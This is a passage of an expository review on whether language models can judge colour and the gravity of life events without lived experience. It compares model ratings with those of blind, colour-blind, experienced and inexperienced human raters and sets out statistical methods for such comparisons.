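The first tests of language models included no blind participants. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared how early language models represent 18 colour words with a standard map of how people see colours. The match was modest but better than chance. The highest correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.26, for a model called BERT.

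Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues found a much closer match two years later. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), they had OpenAI's GPT models rate how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes are. The best model's correlation with human ratings was 0.92 for musical pitch, 0.89 for colour and for loudness, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of instruments. The consonant figure is strong given that two halves of the human group agreed with each other at only 0.46. Each prompt included three real human ratings as examples, which may have helped.

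These results show that text contains a lot of information about the senses. They don't show whether a model's remaining errors come from never having seen or tasted anything, because the people in the comparison had done both. Hauptman and colleagues addressed this by asking 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape. In each pair, many colours would help one object do its job, as with a fairy-tale book, but not the other, as with an instruction manual.

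| Correlation between | All 60 objects | Differences within the 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people and other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people and sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 and blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 and sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 (could be chance) |

Across all 60 objects, blind people agreed with sighted people more than GPT-4 did. The blind participants had never seen the objects either, so lack of sight can't fully explain GPT-4's disagreement with sighted people. The comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-4, though. The study compared blind participants with the average of 40 sighted people, which evens out individual quirks, but compared GPT-4, a single model, with individuals.

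On differences within pairs, however, GPT-4 agreed fairly well with blind people and hardly at all with sighted people. Without blind people as a control group, a researcher would have concluded that GPT-4 was poor at judging which of two similar objects is more colourful, and would have missed that it made much the same distinctions as people who had learned about colour from language. This result rests on only 30 pairs and one model. Hauptman and colleagues still think that GPT-4 and blind people learn in partly different ways, because blind people's distinctions matched sighted people's and GPT-4's did not.

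Participants also explained their answers. One blind participant reasoned that an instruction manual would have one colour so that people could find it among other booklets. GPT-4 wrote that "most I've seen" have a base colour, an accent colour and black text. It had presumably learned how sighted people justify such answers, so a model's explanation is poor evidence of how it reached a judgment.

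It is also unclear whether GPT-4 was trained on images. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version as trained only on text. Marjieh and colleagues describe GPT-4 as trained on images too, but note that researchers were debating this. Any training on images brought no special benefit for colour in Marjieh and colleagues' tests, where GPT-4 improved about as much on pitch, taste and consonants as on colour.

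According to Hauptman and colleagues, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues found that some smaller models call bananas green because they are misled by how often words occur together. Blind people don't seem to make this mistake. Writers seldom mention that a ripe banana is yellow, because readers assume it, but they do mention that an unripe one is green. Accounts of loss could mislead a model in the same way if bereaved people write more about what surprised them than about what everyone expects.

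### Colour metaphors

People also connect colours with things that have none, such as anger or mathematics. In *Statistical or Embodied?* (2025), Nadler, Guilbeault and colleagues compared these associations in people with normal colour vision, colour-blind people, painters and a GPT model. According to Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* (2025), they surveyed more than 500 men with normal vision and more than 150 colour-blind men, and put each question to GPT-3.5 more than 100 times. Participants chose from a dozen colours for words such as "shame", "math" and the invented word "gricker".

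Colour-blind men and men with normal vision mostly associated the same colours with the same words. For any given word, about 20 to 40 percent of the men in each group chose the same colour, compared with the 8 percent expected from guessing. GPT-3.5 was also consistent, but its associations often differed from people's. For example, people most often called "gricker" grey, while GPT-3.5 overwhelmingly called it green. GPT-3.5 also struggled to name the opposite of a word's colour or to explain unfamiliar metaphors. Painters were the most likely to explain such metaphors by drawing on the experience of colour.

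In AIhub's *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), Guilbeault argues that if colour-blind people relied only on patterns in language, their answers should be closer to the model's than to those of people with normal vision. Their answers were not closer to the model's. Guilbeault thinks this is because colour-blind people still have emotions, a rich experience of sound and some experience of colour or shades of grey.

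The result shows that reduced colour vision can't explain how far GPT-3.5's answers were from everyone else's, but it doesn't show that the model differed because it lacks a body. Most colour-blind people see many colours, and the study had no group of people born blind. The model was also old, with weaknesses unrelated to colour. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* reports that GPT-4's ratings of how strongly colours go with various concepts correlated strongly with people's, though on a different task. An invented word also has no true colour, so answering "green" is not a mistake in the way that saying an elephant has fur is.

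Other tests suggest that models learn some kinds of knowledge from text better than others. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) describes a study by Xu and colleagues in which text-only models' ratings of words were closest to people's on features unrelated to the senses or movement. The paper adds that sensory cues in the prompt can bring a text-only model's representations closer to those of models trained on sensory data. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), models answered only 50 to 70 percent of questions about sensory contrasts correctly, and those also trained on images did no better than those trained only on text.

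Developers have since replaced nearly all of these models, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. If the unevenness persists, models may judge events less well when their gravity comes mainly from what the body goes through, as with chronic pain, than when it comes from what a person loses.

### From colour to gravity

A blind student could learn how colours are related, and place all nine names correctly on the colour circle, without knowing what red is like. Turning the circle over would not change those relations. Gravity is different because events run from less to more serious, so reversing a list of life events would make a parking fine worse than the death of a child. To judge gravity, a rater has to know which events are worse and roughly how much worse, as well as which are alike.

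Text contains information about how grave events are, because people write about which losses were worse. Nobody can describe the look of red as directly. In this respect, a model should learn how grave an event is more easily than how a colour looks.

People may also not perceive an event's gravity the way they perceive colour. In brain scans that Harvard (2019) reported on, people born blind responded to "red" in the same areas as to "justice". Alfonso Caramazza, one of the researchers, said that red is as abstract to them as virtue is to sighted people. Nobody can see justice, and people learn much of what they know about it from language. If gravity is like justice, a judge who relies on testimony is at no particular disadvantage. But someone who thinks that a judge must have felt something bad to know what badness is will say that gravity is more like red.

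Testimony about colour is probably more reliable than testimony about grief, though. Two people can look at the same tomato and correct each other's use of "red", so what they write about colours is fairly consistent. They can't compare their griefs this way, and they have reasons to hide or exaggerate what they feel. A model could recover the colour circle almost perfectly from text and still learn a distorted ranking of how serious different losses are.

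The analogy between these people and AI models is weakest on feelings, which would matter most to a critic of AI judgments. People born blind can touch, hear, suffer and lose people they love. People born without pain have been afraid and have grieved, and their empathy seems to have helped them judge the pain of others. If people rely on such feelings to make up for a missing sense, a model that feels nothing can't make up for it in the same way.

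Testing a model is the only direct way to find out whether a judge needs such feelings. But a poor result would be hard to interpret, because it might come from the lack of feelings or from an ordinary weakness that a later model no longer has.

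## What does a model's agreement show once raters are split by experience?

Researchers who test a model's judgments of gravity usually compare its ratings with pooled ratings from people who lived through the event and people who didn't. The share who lived through it varies by event, so the same model can look accurate on one event and inaccurate on another, even if it judges both equally well.

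### How the pooled average depends on who is in the pool

Call the experiencers' average rating of an event *E*, the non-experiencing raters' average *N*, and the model's rating *M*. If a share *p* of the raters has lived through the event, the pooled average is

*pE* + (1 − *p*)*N*

The numbers in the following table are invented. Each of two events gets an average rating of 80 from raters who lived through it and 70 from those who didn't. Three percent of the raters lived through the first event, and 70 percent lived through the second. Model A rates both events at 70, and Model B rates both at 80.

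| | Rare event | Common event |
|---|---|---|
| Share of experiencers (*p*) | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| Pooled average | 70.3 | 77 |
| Model A's distance from the pool | 0.3 | 7 |
| Model A's distance from experiencers | 10 | 10 |
| Model B's distance from the pool | 9.7 | 3 |
| Model B's distance from experiencers | 0 | 0 |

Model A's ratings are 10 points from those of the people who lived through the event, for both the rare event and the common one. A researcher who looked only at the pooled ratings would conclude that Model A judges the rare event almost perfectly and the common one rather poorly. For the rare event, the researcher would also prefer Model A to Model B, although Model B agrees exactly with the people who lived through it.

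About three percent of raters in the British survey by Wallace and colleagues were widowed, so a model that matches the survey's average rating for the death of a spouse has mostly matched the ratings of people who never lost one.

Researchers can't recover the two groups' averages from only the pooled average and the share of experiencers. A pooled average of 77 with 70 percent experiencers fits an *E* of 80 and an *N* of 70, but also an *E* of 74 and an *N* of 84. Experiencers consider the event worse than other people do in the first case, and less bad in the second. To separate the two groups, researchers have to ask each rater whether he or she has lived through the event.

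*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can agree with a pool of raters overall but not with every group in it. When rating how safe chatbot conversations are, four models agreed with the whole pool well enough to stand in for one of its members. The researchers then repeated the test within each of 13 groups, defined by age, education, gender and race. Only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. Some of those failures may be due to chance, because each model had to pass 13 tests. Chance failures are less of a problem when raters are split by experience, because that needs only two groups, those who lived through the event and those who didn't.

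Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, discuss a similar problem with offensive language, where often a single sensitive rater, frequently from an underrepresented group, notices the offence and is outvoted by the majority. They suggest giving such raters more weight. Widowed people in a general survey are in the same position, since a few hundred people who have never lost a partner outnumber them.

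### Excess distance

To find out how much of a model's error people without the experience share, researchers need to compare it with both groups. For a single event, excess distance is

|*M* − *E*| − |*N* − *E*|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each gap counts, not its direction. In the invented example, *E* is 80 and *N* is 70, so the non-experiencing raters are 10 points from the experiencers.

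- A model that answers 70 is also 10 points away, so its excess distance is 0.
- A model that answers 60 is 20 points away, so its excess distance is 10.
- A model that answers 78 is only 2 points away, so its excess distance is −8.

For a list of events, researchers can average the results. What an excess distance means depends on how well the non-experiencing raters did.

| Excess distance | Non-experiencing raters are close to experiencers | Non-experiencing raters are far from experiencers |
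|---|---|---|
| About zero | The model rates the events well, as people who never lived through them do. | The model is about as far off as people who never lived through the events. If it errs in the same direction, lack of lived experience could explain its errors. |
| Clearly positive | Not having lived through the events is not enough to explain the model's errors, because people can lack that experience and still rate them well. | Not having lived through the events could explain part of the model's error, but not the extra part. |
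| Clearly negative | This can hardly happen, because the non-experiencing raters have almost no error to improve on. | The model comes closer to experiencers than other people do, so a judge can avoid at least some of those people's errors without living through the events. |

None of these results shows whether a judge needs to have felt anything. People who have never lost a spouse have still been sad, lonely and afraid, so subtracting their error from the model's accounts only for the effect of not having lost a spouse. Even if a model matched the experiencers on every event, its ratings couldn't establish that it has no feelings, so they wouldn't prove that a judge can do without them.

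Small groups can also distort excess distance in the model's favour. Suppose the average rating of an event would be 80 among all experiencers and also among all non-experiencers, and a researcher asks 16 people from each group. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the two groups' averages will typically differ by between 5 and 6 points by chance. A model that answers exactly 80 will typically be only about 4 points from the experiencers' average, because its answer has no sampling error. The model will therefore seem to match experiencers better than the non-experiencing raters do, although there is no real difference. Researchers can remove most of this advantage by recruiting many more non-experiencing raters, who are usually easy to find.

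### When the model makes the same mistakes

A model that answers 90 in the invented example also has an excess distance of 0, because its answer is 10 points above the experiencers' and the non-experiencing raters' is 10 points below. So an excess distance of 0 can mean either that the model shares the non-experiencing raters' mistake or that it makes a different mistake of the same size.

If a health service checks the public's ratings against a model's, it matters whether the two are wrong in the same direction. Healthy people tend to rate trouble walking as worse than patients do, and depression as less bad. If the model's ratings are off in the same directions, they will agree with the public's and seem to confirm them. If they are off in the opposite directions, the disagreement will at least show that something needs checking, and averaging the two sets of ratings would bring them closer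 to the patients'.

There is good reason to expect models to share mistakes with people who never lived through an event, since models learn from text those people helped write. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) gave models headlines designed to elicit bias and found that their responses often mirrored human biases. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors a model shares with the human raters, which is true of any test that treats those raters as the standard.

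Models also share mistakes with one another, so asking many of them doesn't solve the problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label sentences that many people had already labeled, across three language-reasoning tasks. The models' combined answers reproduced the spread of human answers only about as well as two to four randomly drawn human labels would have. Li and colleagues estimate that adding any number of models of the same kind would not raise that figure above four.

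Researchers can look for shared mistakes by checking whether the model's errors (*M* − *E*) and the non-experiencing raters' errors (*N* − *E*) are correlated across events. But both errors use the same experiencers' average, so chance variation in that average makes them look more alike than they are. If the few widowed people in a survey happen to give unusually high ratings, the model and the non-widowed raters will both seem to underrate widowhood. One solution is to split the experiencers randomly in half, using one half to calculate the model's errors and the other to calculate the non-experiencing raters' errors.

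A model can disagree with people who lived through an event without being wrong. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three trained people classify texts from 14 political science studies, using the same instructions. Recent models agreed with the people about as often as the people agreed with one another, and the models disagreed most about texts that also divided the people. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement improved among the people and between people and models.

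Raters of life events also receive vague instructions. One widow may rate the first month after the death, while another may rate the ten years that followed. If a model differs from people who lived through the events mainly where those people disagree with each other, researchers should first check whether everyone was answering the same question.

### One person or the average of many

An average of several people's ratings is more reliable than one person's rating, because individual quirks partly cancel out. Reliability here is the correlation you would expect between two independent sets of ratings of the same events. If single raters have a reliability of *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters:

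*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.40, the average of five raters has a reliability of (5 × 0.40) / (1 + 4 × 0.40), or 0.77. *Better Together*, which tested how consistently people can grade intelligence reports, found a similar improvement in real groups. Reliability rose from 0.50 for the average of two raters to 0.61 for three and 0.90 for fifteen.

The reliability of the ratings limits how high a model can score. Even a model that exactly matched people's average judgment would have an expected correlation of only 0.63 with a single rater, because individual raters differ unpredictably from that average. Its expected correlation with the average of five raters would be 0.88. (These limits are the square roots of the two reliabilities.) A model that correlates at 0.60 with single raters has therefore done better than one that correlates at 0.75 with five-person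 averages, because it is closer to its limit.

Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, showed that the choice of comparison matters a great deal. He had GPT-4 and new groups of people rate English words, then compared both with published averages from earlier raters. The task closest to judging gravity was rating how positive or negative a word's meaning is. GPT-4's ratings had an average correlation of 0.75 with the published ones, compared with 0.55 for individual people, and GPT-4 did better than about 80 percent of them.

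Trott then averaged people's ratings in groups of increasing size to see how many people it took to beat GPT-4. It took 11 for positive and negative meaning, but only three for how concrete a word is and two for how closely two uses of a word are related. So GPT-4 did better than most individuals but worse than a small group. For positive and negative meaning, though, no group beat GPT-4 when Trott used a correlation based on the ratings themselves instead of their order.

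In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) define a system's *rater equivalence* as the smallest number of people whose combined judgment matches its performance. They recommend scoring the system against one rater at a time and averaging the scores, instead of scoring it against a majority vote.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agreed with the average of the other participants better than 29 of 36 individuals did. Adding people to a group brought its average much closer to everyone else's, but adding runs of the model produced only modest gains, so a hundred answers from one model shouldn't count as a hundred raters.

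The same problem can change the sign of an excess distance. Suppose experiencers rate an event at 80 on average, and two people who never lived through it rate it at 50 and 90. The two people's average rating is 70, which is 10 points from the experiencers' average, but their individual ratings are 30 and 10 points away, or 20 on average. A model that answers 65 is 15 points away. Its excess distance is 5 if researchers subtract the distance of the two people's average rating, but −5 if they subtract the average of the two individual distances.

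The group average shows what people who never lived through the event collectively know about it. The individual distances show how well one such person would do, which matters more to someone deciding whether to ask a neighbour or a chatbot. So a study that compares models with individuals on one list of events and with averages on another can't show which list the models did better on.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean agreement

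Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains why finding no statistically significant difference between two groups doesn't show that they agree, though researchers often conclude that it does. A significance test checks whether a difference is larger than chance would easily produce. If a study is too small, even an important difference can fail that test.

Suppose 16 widowed people rate widowhood 3 points higher on average than 500 other people do, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20. The 90 percent confidence interval, a range of differences compatible with the data, runs from about −5 to 11 points. The difference is not statistically significant because the interval includes zero, but the data are also compatible with a serious disagreement of 11 points.

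To show that two groups agree, researchers have to decide in advance on the largest difference that would be too small to matter, called the *equivalence margin*. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and the other to rule out an equally large difference in the opposite direction. The groups count as equivalent only if both tests succeed, which means that the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference has to lie within the margin.

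With a margin of 5 points, the 16 widowed people and 500 others are neither significantly different nor equivalent. Lakens calls this result undetermined, and only more data can resolve it. In a very large study, two groups can be both significantly different and equivalent. If the interval runs from 0.5 to 1.5 points, there is almost certainly a difference, but it is too small to matter.

Showing that average ratings agree requires many raters. According to Lakens, if there is no real difference between two groups, researchers need about 70 people in each for an 80 percent chance of showing that the averages are within half a standard deviation of each other, and about 429 in each to show that they are within a fifth. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, those margins are 10 points and 4 points. Even with unlimited raters who have never lost a partner, a researcher would need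 more than 200 widowed raters for the 4-point margin. General surveys rarely include that many, so researchers would have to recruit widowed people specifically.

### How to set the margin

Ideally, the margin depends on what people notice or care about. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of patients with lower back pain who mark their pain on a 100-millimetre line. They say they feel slightly better, instead of the same, when the difference reaches 9 millimetres. Researchers could set a margin for gravity in a similar way. They would ask experiencers to compare pairs of events, then find how far apart two ratings have to be before most experiencers call one event worse.

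Where nothing like this is available, Lakens suggests using the smallest difference the study is large enough to detect, though this doesn't establish whether a smaller difference would matter. Some proposed margins are very strict. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) suggests 0.05 for standardized effects. By the formula Lakens uses, comparing two group averages with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations would take almost 7,000 people per group.

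The margin can also be based on how much people disagree with one another. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced each member of a human panel in turn with a model and measured whether agreement within the panel changed. They took their margin from the gap in agreement between two groups of people. The model was equivalent to a human rater for film ratings (*p* = 0.004), but the test did not establish equivalence for material from the fact-checking site PolitiFact (*p* = 0.155). The PolitiFact data couldn't rule out a difference larger than the margin, but this doesn't prove that the model rated differently from people.

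Omar and colleagues adjust the margin to the task. They replace one of three human ratings of each item with the model's and allow disagreement within the panel to grow by up to a tenth. The margin is therefore wider for tasks on which people disagree more often. When people hardly agree at all, a model that answers at random can pass, so they recommend using the method only when agreement is at least 0.2, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement. They found that about 100 items are often enough.

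Their main test is for *non-inferiority*, which means that the model is not worse than a human rater by more than the margin. A model that is much better than the rater passes this test but would fail an equivalence test. To find out whether a model's ratings are good enough to use, a researcher only needs to show that its excess distance does not exceed the margin. But to show that a model is as far off as people who never lived through the events, the researcher has to rule out large differences in both directions.

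These tests show whether a model agrees with a particular panel. If the panel includes only people who have never been widowed, a model can pass by making the same mistakes they do. Running the same test on widowed people would show whether the model also agrees with them. A model that passes with the first panel but falls clearly outside the margin with the second judges widowhood like someone who has not been through it.

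Calderon and colleagues describe a method that comes closer to measuring excess distance. It helps researchers who have one expert's answers decide whether a model or a non-expert should do the remaining work. For each item, they check whether the model's answer or the non-expert's is closer to the expert's. They repeat this for each non-expert, and the model passes if it does reliably well enough against at least half of them. To apply the method to gravity, researchers could replace the expert's answers with the experiencers' average, and the non-experts with people who never lived through the events.

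The method counts how often the model is closer, but not by how much. Suppose a model is one point closer than a non-experiencing rater for 70 events and 40 points further away for another 30. The model would win the count easily, even though it would be more than 11 points further away on average. Calderon and colleagues also give models an allowance because models cost less than people, though they recommend dropping it in studies of whether models outperform people. The allowance makes sense for someone choosing between a model and human raters, but it would bias a study of whether experience matters.

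### Who counts as not having lived through it

Excess distance is only as informative as the division between the two groups, and many people are hard to place. The first step is to specify who undergoes the event. The Dutch families Hoppe interviewed had lived through a husband's or father's dementia, but none of them had dementia themselves. A daughter in such a family is an experiencer if the event is "a parent develops dementia" and a non-experiencing rater if it is "developing dementia".

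Close witnesses such as relatives and nurses still know more than most people about an event they haven't lived through. A nurse on a cancer ward has seen hundreds of patients go through chemotherapy and heard many of them talk about it. If researchers put nurses and relatives in the non-experiencing group, the group's ratings may be unusually accurate, which would make a model look worse by comparison. Nurses are still useful as a comparison group. Like a model, they have far more testimony than most people, but they have also seen patients' faces and looked after them for weeks, so researchers should report their ratings separately.

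People with related losses need their own group too. A woman whose partner died before they could marry has suffered essentially the same loss as a widow, and a man who has lost both parents is closer to widowhood than someone who has never lost anybody. Researchers could replace the single yes-or-no question with one that asks whether each rater has lived through the event, lived through something similar, watched someone close go through it, or done none of these.

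Splitting raters by experience would also help show which kind of experience matters. If people who have lost a parent rate widowhood much as widows do, while people who have lost nobody are 10 points off, related experience probably helps. If both groups match widows' ratings equally well, they may be relying mainly on testimony. People who have lost nobody would also be the fairest comparison for a model, which has no losses of its own to draw on.

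Some people who lived through the event will end up in the wrong group because they don't want to disclose it. This is likely for sexual assault and time in jail. Suppose a fifth of the raters classed as non-experiencers have lived through the event. With the invented averages of 80 for experiencers and 70 for non-experiencers, the second group's average rises to 72, and the difference between the groups shrinks from 10 points to 8. People without the experience will then seem better at judging it than they are. An anonymous questionnaire reduces the problem, and so does letting people decline to answer and leaving those who do out of both groups.

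The two groups should also be as similar as possible apart from the experience. Widowed people, for example, are older than average, and older people rate some events differently whether or not they have lived through them. The following numbers are also invented.

| | Widowed | Never widowed |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating by older people | 80 | 78 |
| Average rating by younger people | 70 | 68 |
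| Share of the group who are older | 90% | 20% |
| Average for the whole group | 79 | 70 |

Widowed and never-widowed raters differ by 9 points overall, but by only 2 among people of the same age. A researcher who ignored age would attribute the other 7 points to losing a spouse. To avoid this, researchers can match each widowed rater with a never-widowed rater of similar age, sex and education, or compare the groups within each age band and average the differences.

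Researchers should match people on things that were settled before the event, such as year of birth, rather than on everything they can measure. Widowhood often leaves people poorer, lonelier and living alone. If researchers compare widows only with other people who are poor, lonely and living alone, they remove part of the effect of widowhood and may conclude that experience makes little difference.

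Country is harder to control for, particularly with war. If the raters who lived through a war are from a country at war and the other raters are from a peaceful one, the groups will probably also differ in language, income and how they use rating scales. It would be better to compare people from the same country, such as those who lived through the fighting and those of the same age who were abroad at the time. Those who were abroad may differ in other ways, but they share a language and an upbringing with the people who stayed.

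Researchers can also have both groups rate ordinary events that most of them have lived through, such as moving house. If people in the country at war also rate moving house 5 points higher, part of the difference between the groups' ratings of war may come from how they use the scale. However, moving house may really be harder in a country at war, so this check works only with events that are about equally serious in both places.

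The choice of country also affects the comparison with the model. Trott points out that people should ask which humans a model represents as well as how many. Much of a model's training text comes from rich Western countries, so the model may disagree with Nigerian widows for the same reasons that American widows do. To separate culture from experience, researchers need to recruit widowed and never-widowed raters from the same country and tell the model which country's people it is rating the event for.

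## How do models compare with human readers who were not there?

Calculating excess distance requires ratings of the same events from people who lived through them, people who did not, and a model. The public dataset crowd-enVENT comes close to providing the two sets of human ratings. Tak and Gratch (2024) used it to test OpenAI's GPT-4 in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*. They knew of no other dataset in which both the writers and the readers of the same accounts had made judgments of this kind.

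### Accounts rated by their writers and by strangers

For the crowd-enVENT dataset, 2,379 paid English speakers completed sentences such as "I felt anger when". They wrote 6,600 accounts, averaging about 20 words each. The events included baking a strawberry cobbler and facing a housemate with a knife.

The writers then rated how well each of 21 statements described the event, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Psychologists call these judgments about what an event means to the person *appraisals*. They include whether the event was sudden, who caused it and how much control the person had. No statement is directly about how grave the event was, but several cover aspects of gravity, such as how unpleasant the event was, whether the writer had expected important consequences, and how much energy it took to deal with.

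Five strangers read each of 1,200 accounts, with the emotion words blanked out, and tried to answer as the writer had. They were therefore predicting one person's answers, not judging how serious such an event usually is.

The collection also underrepresents the gravest events. When asked for something sad, so many people wrote about deaths and illnesses that the researchers told later writers to choose other subjects. They did the same with accidents and abuse.

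The researchers asked readers whether they had been through a comparable experience, but didn't choose them on that basis. Some had, so the readers are only an approximate control group.

The researchers compared readers who reported a similar experience with readers who reported little or none. To measure error, they squared the gap between each reader's rating and the writer's, averaged the squares and took the square root, so large gaps count more. The error was 1.60 points for the first group and 1.58 for the second. The second group's advantage is tiny but statistically significant. The researchers suggest that these readers relied on the text alone and were not misled by their own memories.

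Similar experience evidently gave readers no general advantage in predicting a stranger's answers. But this result averages over many ordinary events and over all 21 statements, many of which have little to do with gravity. Having lost a child might help a reader a great deal in understanding another parent's loss, even if having had a dull holiday doesn't help with understanding someone else's.

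Sometimes all the readers agreed on an emotion but were wrong about what the writer had felt. One person, asked for an event that had caused pride, wrote about organising an aunt's funeral. Another described breaking up with a partner as an event that had caused no particular emotion. In both cases, all the readers chose sadness, the usual reaction to such events.

### GPT-4 among the readers

Tak and Gratch gave GPT-4 the same 1,200 accounts and asked it to rate the same statements. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The table shows the five statements closest in meaning to gravity. "Average reader" means the average of the five readers' ratings.

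| Statement (shortened) | Writer and average reader | Writer and GPT-4 | GPT-4 and average reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event was unpleasant | 0.768 | 0.767 | 0.909 |
| I expected important consequences | 0.474 | 0.427 | 0.665 |
| I tried to shut it out of my mind | 0.494 | 0.517 | 0.783 |
| It took a great deal of energy | 0.441 | 0.478 | 0.720 |
| I expected to live easily with the consequences | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.081 |

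GPT-4 agreed with the writers about as well as the average reader did on unpleasantness, slightly better on effort and slightly worse on important consequences. The average reader did better on 15 of the 21 statements, and GPT-4 did better on the other six. Alpha measures agreement rather than distance, but these figures suggest that GPT-4 was not much further from the writers than the average reader was on the statements closest to gravity.

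In an earlier study, Tak and Gratch compared GPT models only with people describing their own memories. The models had trouble predicting how intense people's emotions were and how they coped. Without human readers, nobody could tell whether this was a weakness of the models or a limit of judging from someone else's account. In crowd-enVENT, human readers were no better than GPT-4 at predicting whether writers expected to live easily with the consequences (last row), and both did little better than chance.

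GPT-4 also agreed more with the average reader than with the writer on 20 of the 21 statements. If GPT-4 and the readers had differed from the writers' ratings in unrelated ways, and alpha behaves roughly like a correlation, their agreement with each other would be about the product of the first two columns. That product is about 0.59 for unpleasantness and 0.21 for effort. The actual figures were 0.909 and 0.720, so GPT-4 and the readers must often have missed the writers' ratings in the same direction.

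GPT-4 and the readers may have shared a mistaken idea of what such events are like. But the difference could also come from how the writers used the scale. If a writer gives effort a 3 where most people would give the same ordeal a 5, GPT-4 and the readers will both seem to overrate it. Researchers could separate these explanations if several people had rated the same event from experience, but each event in crowd-enVENT has only one writer.

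Tak and Gratch conclude that GPT-4 judges events from the viewpoint of an average observer. They think this viewpoint is better suited to writing stories than to therapy, where a program has to follow what a particular person feels.

### One reader or five

Whether GPT-4 does better than people on these accounts depends on how many people it is compared with. Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings*, first compared it with single readers. One run of GPT-4 had an error of 1.45 points, against 1.57 for a single reader, and GPT-4 was closer to the writers' ratings on all 21 statements.

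Ruder and colleagues then compared the most common answer among the five readers with the most common answer among five runs of GPT-4. The readers now had the lower error, 0.99 against 1.12 for GPT-4, and did better on 18 of the 21 statements.

However, these two figures are hard to reconcile with an earlier result. The researchers who built crowd-enVENT had calculated an error of 1.46 for the most common answer among the same readers. Those researchers broke ties in favour of more confident readers, but Ruder and colleagues got 1.06 with a similar rule.

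We can check whether the order reverses, and we don't need the disputed figures to do it. A rater's squared error has one part that all raters of the same kind share and another that is specific to that rater. Averaging several raters reduces only the second part, which is about half the squared difference between two raters. Two readers of the same account typically differed by 1.48 points, while two runs of GPT-4 differed by 0.61.

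| | Readers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of one rater or run | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Part peculiar to that rater or run | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Part that all of them share | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Estimated error of an average of five (points) | 1.26 | 1.40 |

By this rough estimate, GPT-4 is more accurate than one reader but less accurate than the average of five, because its runs mostly repeat the same errors. The published error of 0.99 also appears too low, since by the same calculation even the average of an unlimited number of readers would have an error of about 1.17.

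GPT-4's shared error is larger than the readers', so people collectively knew something about these events that GPT-4 missed or misused. Their related experience could explain this, but so could the way GPT-4 used the five-point scale. RoBERTa, a much older and smaller model, reached an error of 1.40 after training on thousands of the writers' own ratings, so a lack of lived experience can't account for all of GPT-4's error.

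Missing information probably explains much of the gap between the writers' judgments and everyone else's. Ruder and colleagues found that GPT-4 and human readers both did better with longer accounts, up to about 400 or 500 characters. Around 800 of the 1,200 accounts had 100 characters or fewer. One writer said only that they had been afraid when going into hospital. Even a reader who had spent a lot of time in hospitals had to guess whether the writer was there for an operation or to visit someone.

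### Events that nobody in the study lived through

Many studies comparing models with human readers, including newer ones, use invented events or single words. Nobody lived through these events, so the studies can only show whether models judge them as human outsiders do.

Tak and Gratch compared GPT-4 with human readers on 200 short stories from an earlier brain-imaging project. In one story, a student fails half of a quiz because her instructor forgot to assign the readings. The stories leave out how the character reacted. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95 for how pleasant the situation was, 0.94 for how sad the character would be, and 0.84 for whether the consequences would last.

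Patients born without pain gave lower ratings to painful events when nobody visibly reacted, but GPT-4 matched people's judgments without a description of the character's reaction. The stories were easy to judge, though, because the researchers had written each one to evoke a particular emotion. People picked that emotion from a list of 20 about 65 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent expected from guessing.

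*Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with large groups of people. GPT-4o's ratings of how much words and pictures convey happiness, sadness, anger, fear and disgust had a similarly high correlation with people's average ratings, about 0.9. The study didn't separate people by what they had been through, and its figures are for averages, not for one writer's rating of one event.

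*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) asked 72 Americans and eight newer models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, to imagine that they had recently been in various everyday situations. It told them which emotion they had felt, then asked 17 questions about each situation, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it took.

The models broadly agreed with people about how emotions differ, but they rated situations involving the same emotion as more alike than people did, and situations involving different emotions as less alike. Models from different companies also agreed with one another more than different groups of people did. Asking a model to answer as a person of a particular background changed its ratings but not this pattern.

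If models treat gravity the same way, they could rank types of event well and still miss differences within a type. A model might correctly rate widowhood far above moving house, but give nearly the same rating to a widow who had lost her only companion and a widow with a large family around her. *Too Categorical to be Human* didn't test this. Some of the variety in people's ratings may be noise, since each question about a situation received fewer than four human answers on average.

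### Trauma and leaving the military

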